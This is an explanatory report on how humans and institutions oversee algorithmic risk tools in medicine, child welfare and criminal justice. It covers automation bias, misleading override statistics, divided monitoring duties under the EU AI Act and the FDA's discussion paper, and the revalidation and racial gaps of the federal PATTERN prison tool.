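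Workers were more likely to follow scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all cases displayed as mandatory and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly put in that group. They had to ask a supervisor to overrule a mandatory investigation, which may explain part of the difference.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers succeeded. The workers could still hear the call and look up the correct values in the family's records. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The software also gave no explanation that might have persuaded them to skip the records. The study could not test these reasons because it examined a past fault and did not vary the conditions. Most displayed scores were also right or nearly right, so the study is weaker evidence about systems that fail badly. Workers hired after the software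 arrived might do worse.

The workers may not have noticed a problem with the score. Someone who hears an alarming call and reads a long family history has reason to investigate whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have discovered the fault if the software had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not. Their overrides protected some children but did not alert the county to a fault that affected many cases. Counting the zeros in each input would have been a more direct way to find it.

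In June 2017, a detention tool used by American immigration officers stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that detention recommendations became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. An agency therefore cannot assume that its staff will override a system's recommendations when they get worse.

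### Can a clinician serve as the failsafe?

In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) criticise the policy of relying on clinicians to review and approve AI outputs. They note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means extra documentation and reassuring the patient, and if the tool proves right, the delay harms the patient and may leave the doctor liable.

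They therefore argue that clinicians who already have little time cannot also detect errors in opaque software reliably enough to guarantee patients' safety. They also argue that making clinicians the last check shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

The experiments support the first claim, because a failsafe has to work nearly every time and even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions also make doctors less accurate in the very cases where their check matters. Suppose software errs on 10% of scans. If the radiologist is wrong on 80% of those scans, as Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers were, both are wrong on 8% of all scans. A planner who assumed that the radiologist would err 20% of the time whatever the software suggested would expect only 2%.

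Allegheny County shows that professionals can catch many errors under good conditions, but not reliably enough to serve as a failsafe. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* proposes four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. These are sensible but may not be enough. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training, more than 12 minutes per case and complete freedom to ignore ChatGPT, yet faulty advice still lowered their scores. The kind of error may also matter. A call worker could see in the records that a family had a history the software had counted as zero, whereas a physician had to recognise that a fluent argument from correct facts had led to the wrong diagnosis.

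The experiments do not test the second claim, because no participant faced a lawsuit. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a bail study by Albright, offers some indirect support for the idea that blame affects overrides. It compared cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, presumably because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A doctor who fears liability may likewise follow a recommendation that she doubts.

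Legal and medical writers have reached similar conclusions. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that physicians are poorly prepared to bear final responsibility. *Who's really in the loop?*, a summary of a Lancet paper, calls human oversight more symbolic reassurance than real protection. The child-welfare evidence counts against this stronger claim, because the fault would have left high-risk families without an investigation if the county had acted on its scores automatically. The evidence better supports letting clinicians keep the power to override recommendations while the organisation plans for the errors they will miss.

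### Why override rates show neither good nor bad judgement

Managers can easily count overrides, but they can't safely infer trust from a low rate or vigilance from a high one. Suppose three doctors each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
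| Doctor A | 80 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| Doctor B | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Doctor C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

Doctors A and B override the system equally often, but A more than halves its errors, while B, who overrides at random, nearly doubles them. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city are a real example, since the better and weaker ones overrode at similar rates.

Override rates can also change when the quality of decisions does not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. A court that measured performance by agreement with the recommendations would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

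Comparing outcomes after overrides is better than counting overrides, but a crude comparison is still misleading. In the mid-Atlantic city, high-risk defendants whom judges released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. That gap is little evidence about the quality of the overrides, because the algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier. In Utah, a similar comparison seems to favour the judges. Among defendants whom the assessment recommended releasing, and whose judges had not seen the assessment, 14.0% of those given cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without cash bail. The judges may have recognised riskier people, or the bail itself may have changed the likelihood of rearrest.

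To judge such an override, a court would need to know what would have happened under both decisions, but it sees only one outcome for each person. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups based on the two possible outcomes. Some would be rearrested under either decision, and some under neither. For others, imposing bail would prevent a rearrest, and for the rest it would cause one. If the aim is to prevent crime, imposing bail is useful only where it prevents a rearrest.

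A decision-maker can also have a good reason to depart from an accurate score. Call workers in Allegheny County have to consider recent investigations and limited staff as well as risk, so De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against equating adherence with trust. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) similarly object to clinical studies that measure trust, reliance and acceptance, because these measures often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians.

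### What feedback on past decisions might change

Doctors and judges rarely find out whether they were right to override a recommendation. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant never learns whether he would have returned to court if released, so the mistakes she hears about are releases that went wrong. This feedback could lead her to detain more defendants without making her decisions more accurate.

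The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted similarly. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whose records suggested low risk, but the misconduct rate among the people they released did not detectably change. Telling judges about individual failures may therefore do harm, and feedback should cover many decisions, including overrides that turned out well.

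Even a few hundred cases may be too few to rate one person. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues averaged about 610 cases each. With 83% of defendants released and a misconduct rate of about 16%, a typical judge's rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify which judges do. A court that ranked its judges on such figures would rank many of them too high or too low by chance.

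A court can pool decisions from all its judges and report on types of override. If judges often detain people with out-of-state addresses, for example, the court could tell them how weakly an address predicts a missed hearing. Angelova and colleagues suggest that teaching judges to consider a defendant's financial resources when setting bail may improve their decisions. They did not test this, and different factors may matter in other courts.

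In one experiment, physicians did better when they were shown information about the system's reliability. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than errors that language models tend to share.

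The traffic light warned physicians about the advice in front of them. None of the studies described here tested telling physicians how their earlier decisions turned out, and doing so could backfire. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake came to rely on it less. Doctors who receive a monthly list of the system's errors might therefore start to ignore the system, unless the list also includes cases in which they rejected correct advice.

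A hospital can measure how many wrong recommendations its staff catch without waiting for outcomes. It can run a training session with old cases whose diagnoses are known, alter some of the recommendations, and count how often doctors reject the wrong ones and the right ones. Afterwards it can show each doctor the cases they got wrong. Doctors are probably more alert in an exercise than on a busy shift, so the result is likely to overstate how many errors they catch in practice.

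## Dividing the work between developers, institutions and outside evaluators

Even experienced professionals miss many wrong recommendations, so someone also has to measure how a system performs across all its cases. Developers understand the software best, but the organisations using it have the data on outcomes. Outside evaluators have less at stake than either, though they depend on both for access to the system and its data.

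### The case for developers

If risk scores rise on one ward, the developer's engineers can look inside the system to find out which inputs raised them, while a hospital that sees only the scores has to guess. Developers also employ statisticians, which many of their customers lack. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. Participants described difficulty hiring qualified experts and training existing staff to oversee monitoring.

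Pooling data from many sites can shorten the wait for evidence. The hospital in the earlier example, with ten outcomes a month, needed about 15 months to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity. A developer that pools data from 15 such hospitals collects as many outcomes in one month. This helps only if sensitivity has fallen at all of them, because pooling can hide a fall at one hospital.

The developer also controls updates. It knows when each version went out and can fix a fault for every customer at once. A hospital may learn of an update only when the number of alerts changes.

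*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) divides the monitoring of generative AI roughly between developers and hospitals. Developers would track drift and software stability, and hospitals would check whether clinicians can use the software safely in their daily work. All but two of the researchers work for Google, so the proposal is a developer's view. It does not make either side responsible for monitoring patients' health outcomes. The researchers hope that monitoring will cover outcomes in the long term, but warn that organisations' separate data stores may prevent it.

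That is a serious gap, because a developer without outcomes can check only inputs and outputs, and these can look normal while accuracy falls.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to monitor their own systems too closely. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies lack incentives to report incidents and keep much of the relevant information secret. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when compliance failures are so common. A developer can produce favorable results without falsifying anything by choosing which sites to include or, as the sepsis tests at Mass General Brigham showed, how to define the outcome.

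### What deploying organisations and outsiders add

A hospital or court has records of outcomes, decisions and the reasons for overrides. It also knows about local changes, such as a new scanner or a reminder service, whose effects on the data would puzzle an outside analyst. *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The data scientists found that its AUROC exceeded the usual standard. The oversight committee then asked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient as high-risk, which a nurse would need to know. It was wrong most of the time, though the article gives no exact figures.

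Organisations that deploy these systems have their own reasons to avoid finding faults in them. A hospital that has spent heavily on a system may not want to learn that it was a poor purchase, and a court may fear appeals from defendants who were jailed because of a faulty score.

An outside evaluator avoids some of these conflicts. The University of Michigan researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model were independent of the company but had access to patient outcomes, because they used their own university hospital's records. Most outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to the software and on the deploying organisation for data, and either can refuse. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events, which cannot detect a later decline in performance.

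Mukundan and colleagues propose making independent review part of a document they call a Validity Case. The institution that relies on a system would state exactly what it claims the output means, give its evidence and assumptions, and set out which uses they justify. If the evidence later failed, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it had affected. Reconsidering past decisions goes further than most monitoring plans, and it could help someone already in jail because of a faulty score, whereas repairing the model would help only later defendants.

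### Who monitors in practice

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, analysed a 2023 national survey by the American Hospital Association. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Among hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that had built their own models were more likely to have carried out these evaluations.

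The other 39% presumably relied on accuracy figures from elsewhere or had none. Some of the 61% of hospitals that evaluated accuracy may have tested it only once, before launch, so the share that measured it repeatedly was probably lower. These percentages are three years old, but IHI still reports that most health organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that most lack the staff or money to monitor comprehensively.

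Nobody has settled who should do the work. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among its open questions, along with who should put things right after an incident and how to reduce the burden on users. Its purpose is to record such questions, so it does not recommend an answer. The report is most relevant to advanced generative systems, but the same uncertainty affects simple risk scores.

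Some health organisations give each system three joint owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Any one of them alone could easily misjudge why a system's performance has changed. Suppose the example ward's positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20%. The IT professional can check whether a laboratory feed has failed, the data scientist can calculate how much of the fall is due to the outcome becoming rarer, and the clinical lead will know whether nurses have begun to treat flagged patients earlier.

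Shared ownership also lets each person assume that another will act. IHI recommends that hospitals decide in advance how often they will monitor, which measures the owners must report, and which results will trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the system. A hospital could also name the person who must call the meeting to make that decision.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) divides monitoring between the "provider", usually the developer, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for emergency patient triage, software that helps judges interpret facts and law, and many medical devices.

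Article 72 requires the provider to have a written monitoring plan and run a documented monitoring system in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the decision-support system's lifetime, and use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

Under Article 26, the deployer must:

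- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor it on that basis
- give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
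- report serious incidents immediately.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments on doctors suggest that awareness will not be enough to prevent it.

Mukundan and colleagues point to a less familiar duty in Article 10, concerning assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A developer that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need would have to examine that choice.

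This division broadly matches what each side holds, but the link between the two sides is weak. Deployers must pass information to the provider only "where relevant", and their monitoring is based on the provider's instructions. If those instructions are unhelpful, a hospital could follow them and still not calculate sensitivity. Articles 72 and 26 also exempt sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement agencies, so the developer of a policing tool may never receive the outcome data it needs. None of the three articles calls for an outside evaluator to measure accuracy after deployment.

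The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage and the courts, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

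### The FDA's discussion paper

In the United States, the FDA regulates decision-support software only if it counts as a medical device. The agency's quality rules require new verification when a device's design changes after release. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that a generative system's performance can drift without a design change.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI. The agency suggests ranking the devices' risk by how much the software does on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. For monitoring after release, it raises the possibility of periodically repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. It describes these approaches as proportionate to risk.

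The paper also discusses whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would give whoever does the monitoring much more responsibility, because patients would bear the risk if the monitoring failed. Lenz, who specialises in device regulation, says the FDA has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to adopt it.

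The paper consists largely of proposals and 26 questions, and anyone can comment on them until 19 October 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it imposes no duties. It does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to act on its ideas, and Lenz thinks the agency may need new powers to act on those about monitoring. The paper also leaves out conventional risk scores, such as a sepsis alert that produces a number.

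### How the US government revalidates a prison risk tool

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Justice Department to annually review and revalidate the system that federal prisons use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. The system's risk tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes, then rates the prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Men and women are scored separately, each on one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending.

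The rating affects how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes, or 15 days if they stay at minimum or low risk on both scales. Over 360 days, the higher rate gives them 180 days of credit instead of 120. Prisoners at medium or high risk must also petition the warden to have their credits applied, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

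The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, developed PATTERN in 2019 and also runs its revalidations. For the fourth, it hired Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of RTI International, neither of whom was among the three researchers it had hired in April 2019. The Federal Bureau of Prisons, which uses the tool, supplied the data. The evaluators were therefore outsiders, but the department that owned the tool chose them, paid them and published their results. Even *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), which the department's online library describes as PATTERN's first external validation, shares two of its three authors with the fourth revalidation.

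The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The main outcome was a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years, excluding most traffic offences. The tool, PATTERN, was not yet in use when these people left, so the evaluators reconstructed their scores from older prison assessments.

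The tool ranked people by risk fairly well. Among men, 10% of those at minimum risk were rearrested or returned to custody, compared with 31% at low risk, 59% at medium risk and 78% at high risk. The AUROC on the four scales ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, depending on the length of follow-up, which is close to the 0.75 to 0.79 in the *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

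The results for racial groups were less reassuring. The next table covers men on the general scale, with reoffending defined as a new arrest or a return to custody.

| Group | Reoffending compared with White men who had the same score | Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high rating | Reoffended, but had a minimum or low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 6.6 points lower | 41% | 23% |
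| Hispanic | 4.3 points lower | 23% | 39% |
| Native American | 12.5 points higher | 41% | 25% |
| Asian | 9.3 points lower | 12% | 37% |

PATTERN therefore overstated Black men's risk and understated Native American men's, relative to White men's. The gap for Black men had widened since the previous review, and the gap for Black women had grown from 6.9 to 7.9 points in a year. The violence scale instead understated Black men's risk, since they were 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for a violent act than White men with the same score.

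The evaluators gave priority to the first numerical column, which compares people with equal scores. They noted that when groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can be equally accurate for all of them on every measure. Someone who cared most about prisoners wrongly denied extra credit might look first at the middle column, where the rate for Black men is twice that for White men, and there is no statistical basis for choosing between these two priorities.

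The most concrete correction followed an independent review of the data and computer code behind PATTERN. In January 2021 the Justice Department published a list of errors in how the tool scored, coded and specified its risk factors. A revised form removed scoring mistakes but kept the old weights. The department adopted a rebuilt tool, version 1.3, in April 2022. The Attorney General also moved the cut-offs between risk levels on the general scales, which reduced the tool's racial impact. Neither the rebuilt tool nor the new cut-offs removed the racial gaps at equal scores.

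Some of those gaps may come from using arrests as the outcome, because arrests reflect policing as well as offending. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to record new convictions instead. A year later the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be ready. Counting convictions would exclude arrests that did not end in one, but it would still miss offences for which police arrested nobody.

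According to a footnote in the same review, the Bureau's education scoring counts prisoners on a waiting list for high-school equivalency classes as enrolled, but the version of the tool that the evaluators validated does not. Evaluators who had only the published scoring rules could not have found this discrepancy.

### Four reviews without a cohort from actual use

A larger limitation of PATTERN's annual reviews is that all four done by August 2024 used data on people who left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020. The reviews tested the formula on past records, as a hospital might before switching a system on. They could not show whether PATTERN stayed accurate once its ratings affected release dates and prisoners' incentives to join programmes.

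The next review was to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, some of whom had received PATTERN scores in prison. COVID-19 would have complicated that review because it affected both early releases and arrests. In January 2026, the newest PATTERN review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was still the one from August 2024. The department's duty to report to Congress on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and by March 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's suggestion to consider extending that duty.

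Future evaluators will also need better records. Auditors found inaccurate data on programme participation, which matters because completed programmes count towards the PATTERN score. For about 9% of prisoners, the Bureau's system held conflicting release information, such as two different dates, so it is unclear when the three-year follow-up should begin. Staff completed the first risk assessment on time for only about 75% of new arrivals. According to GAO, the Bureau had begun work on its data by July 2026, but all six of the auditors' recommendations remained open.

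On 24 September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office that will report to its director. The office will evaluate the effectiveness and outcomes of programmes, but its published list of tasks does not include revalidating PATTERN. If the office were given that task, the Bureau would be evaluating a tool that it uses itself.

### Who may stop a system

PATTERN's evaluators could report a growing racial gap but had no power to suspend the tool. The Bureau could not simply stop using it either, because the First Step Act requires a risk assessment. Replacing it required the Attorney General's approval and took more than a year.

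The power to suspend a system at a single hospital should rest with that hospital, because it can act the same day and knows what staff would do without the alerts. The clinical lead is the natural choice to hold this power, with a deputy for nights and holidays, and should act on limits agreed in advance. The data scientist and the IT professional should each be able to demand an immediate decision. A doctor or judge should be free to disregard any recommendation, but one person's distrust is a poor reason to turn off a useful alert for everyone else.

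A fault in the software itself affects every customer, so the developer also needs the power to withdraw a version. Because the developer has a financial reason to delay, a regulator should be able to compel a withdrawal. A developer could also act too abruptly, switching off an alert overnight and leaving a ward with no other way to find patients at risk. Contracts should therefore require notice of a withdrawal, except where continued use is more dangerous than a sudden stop.

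Outside evaluators have the least to lose by using this power, which is an argument for giving it to them too. But they are not accountable for the patients or defendants who would lose the system's help. A right to publish their findings, with a deadline by which the institution must reply, would give those findings force without making the evaluators responsible for the people affected.

### Who is best placed for each task

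The first four rows are the validation tasks from the earlier discussion of doctors and judges.

| Task | Best placed | Reason | Point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a good outcome and a tolerable error | A group set up by the deploying organisation, including professionals and people whom the decisions affect | The choice depends on values and on local work | How much say patients or defendants should have, and whether lawmakers should decide for courts and prisons |
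| Judge one recommendation | The doctor, judge or caseworker | They have the person and the full record in front of them | Whether they should answer for errors that they could not reasonably have seen |
| Review a sample | Professionals who did not make the decisions and do not know whether a person or the software wrote each recommendation | The task needs expertise but invites bias | Who pays for their time, and how much of the reading a language model may do |
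| Measure accuracy across many cases | An analyst at the deploying organisation each year, with an outside evaluator at longer intervals | The organisation has the outcomes, and an outsider has less reason to flatter the system | How small hospitals and courts can afford it, and whether an evaluator whom the owner pays is independent |
| Detect input drift | The deploying organisation for its own data feeds, and the developer for changes across sites | A failed feed is a local matter, while a faulty update affects everyone | How much personal data the developer may receive |
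| Detect performance drift | The deploying organisation, with pooled results from the developer or a group of hospitals | Detection needs local outcomes, but one site may have too few | Who controls the pooled data and who may publish them |
| Stop the system at one site | A named clinical lead or the equivalent in a court or agency | This person can act quickly and arrange a substitute | Whether suspension should be automatic once a limit is crossed |
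| Stop the system everywhere | The developer, with a regulator able to compel it | Only the developer can withdraw a version from every site | How much evidence a regulator needs, and who acts when a government department owns the tool |
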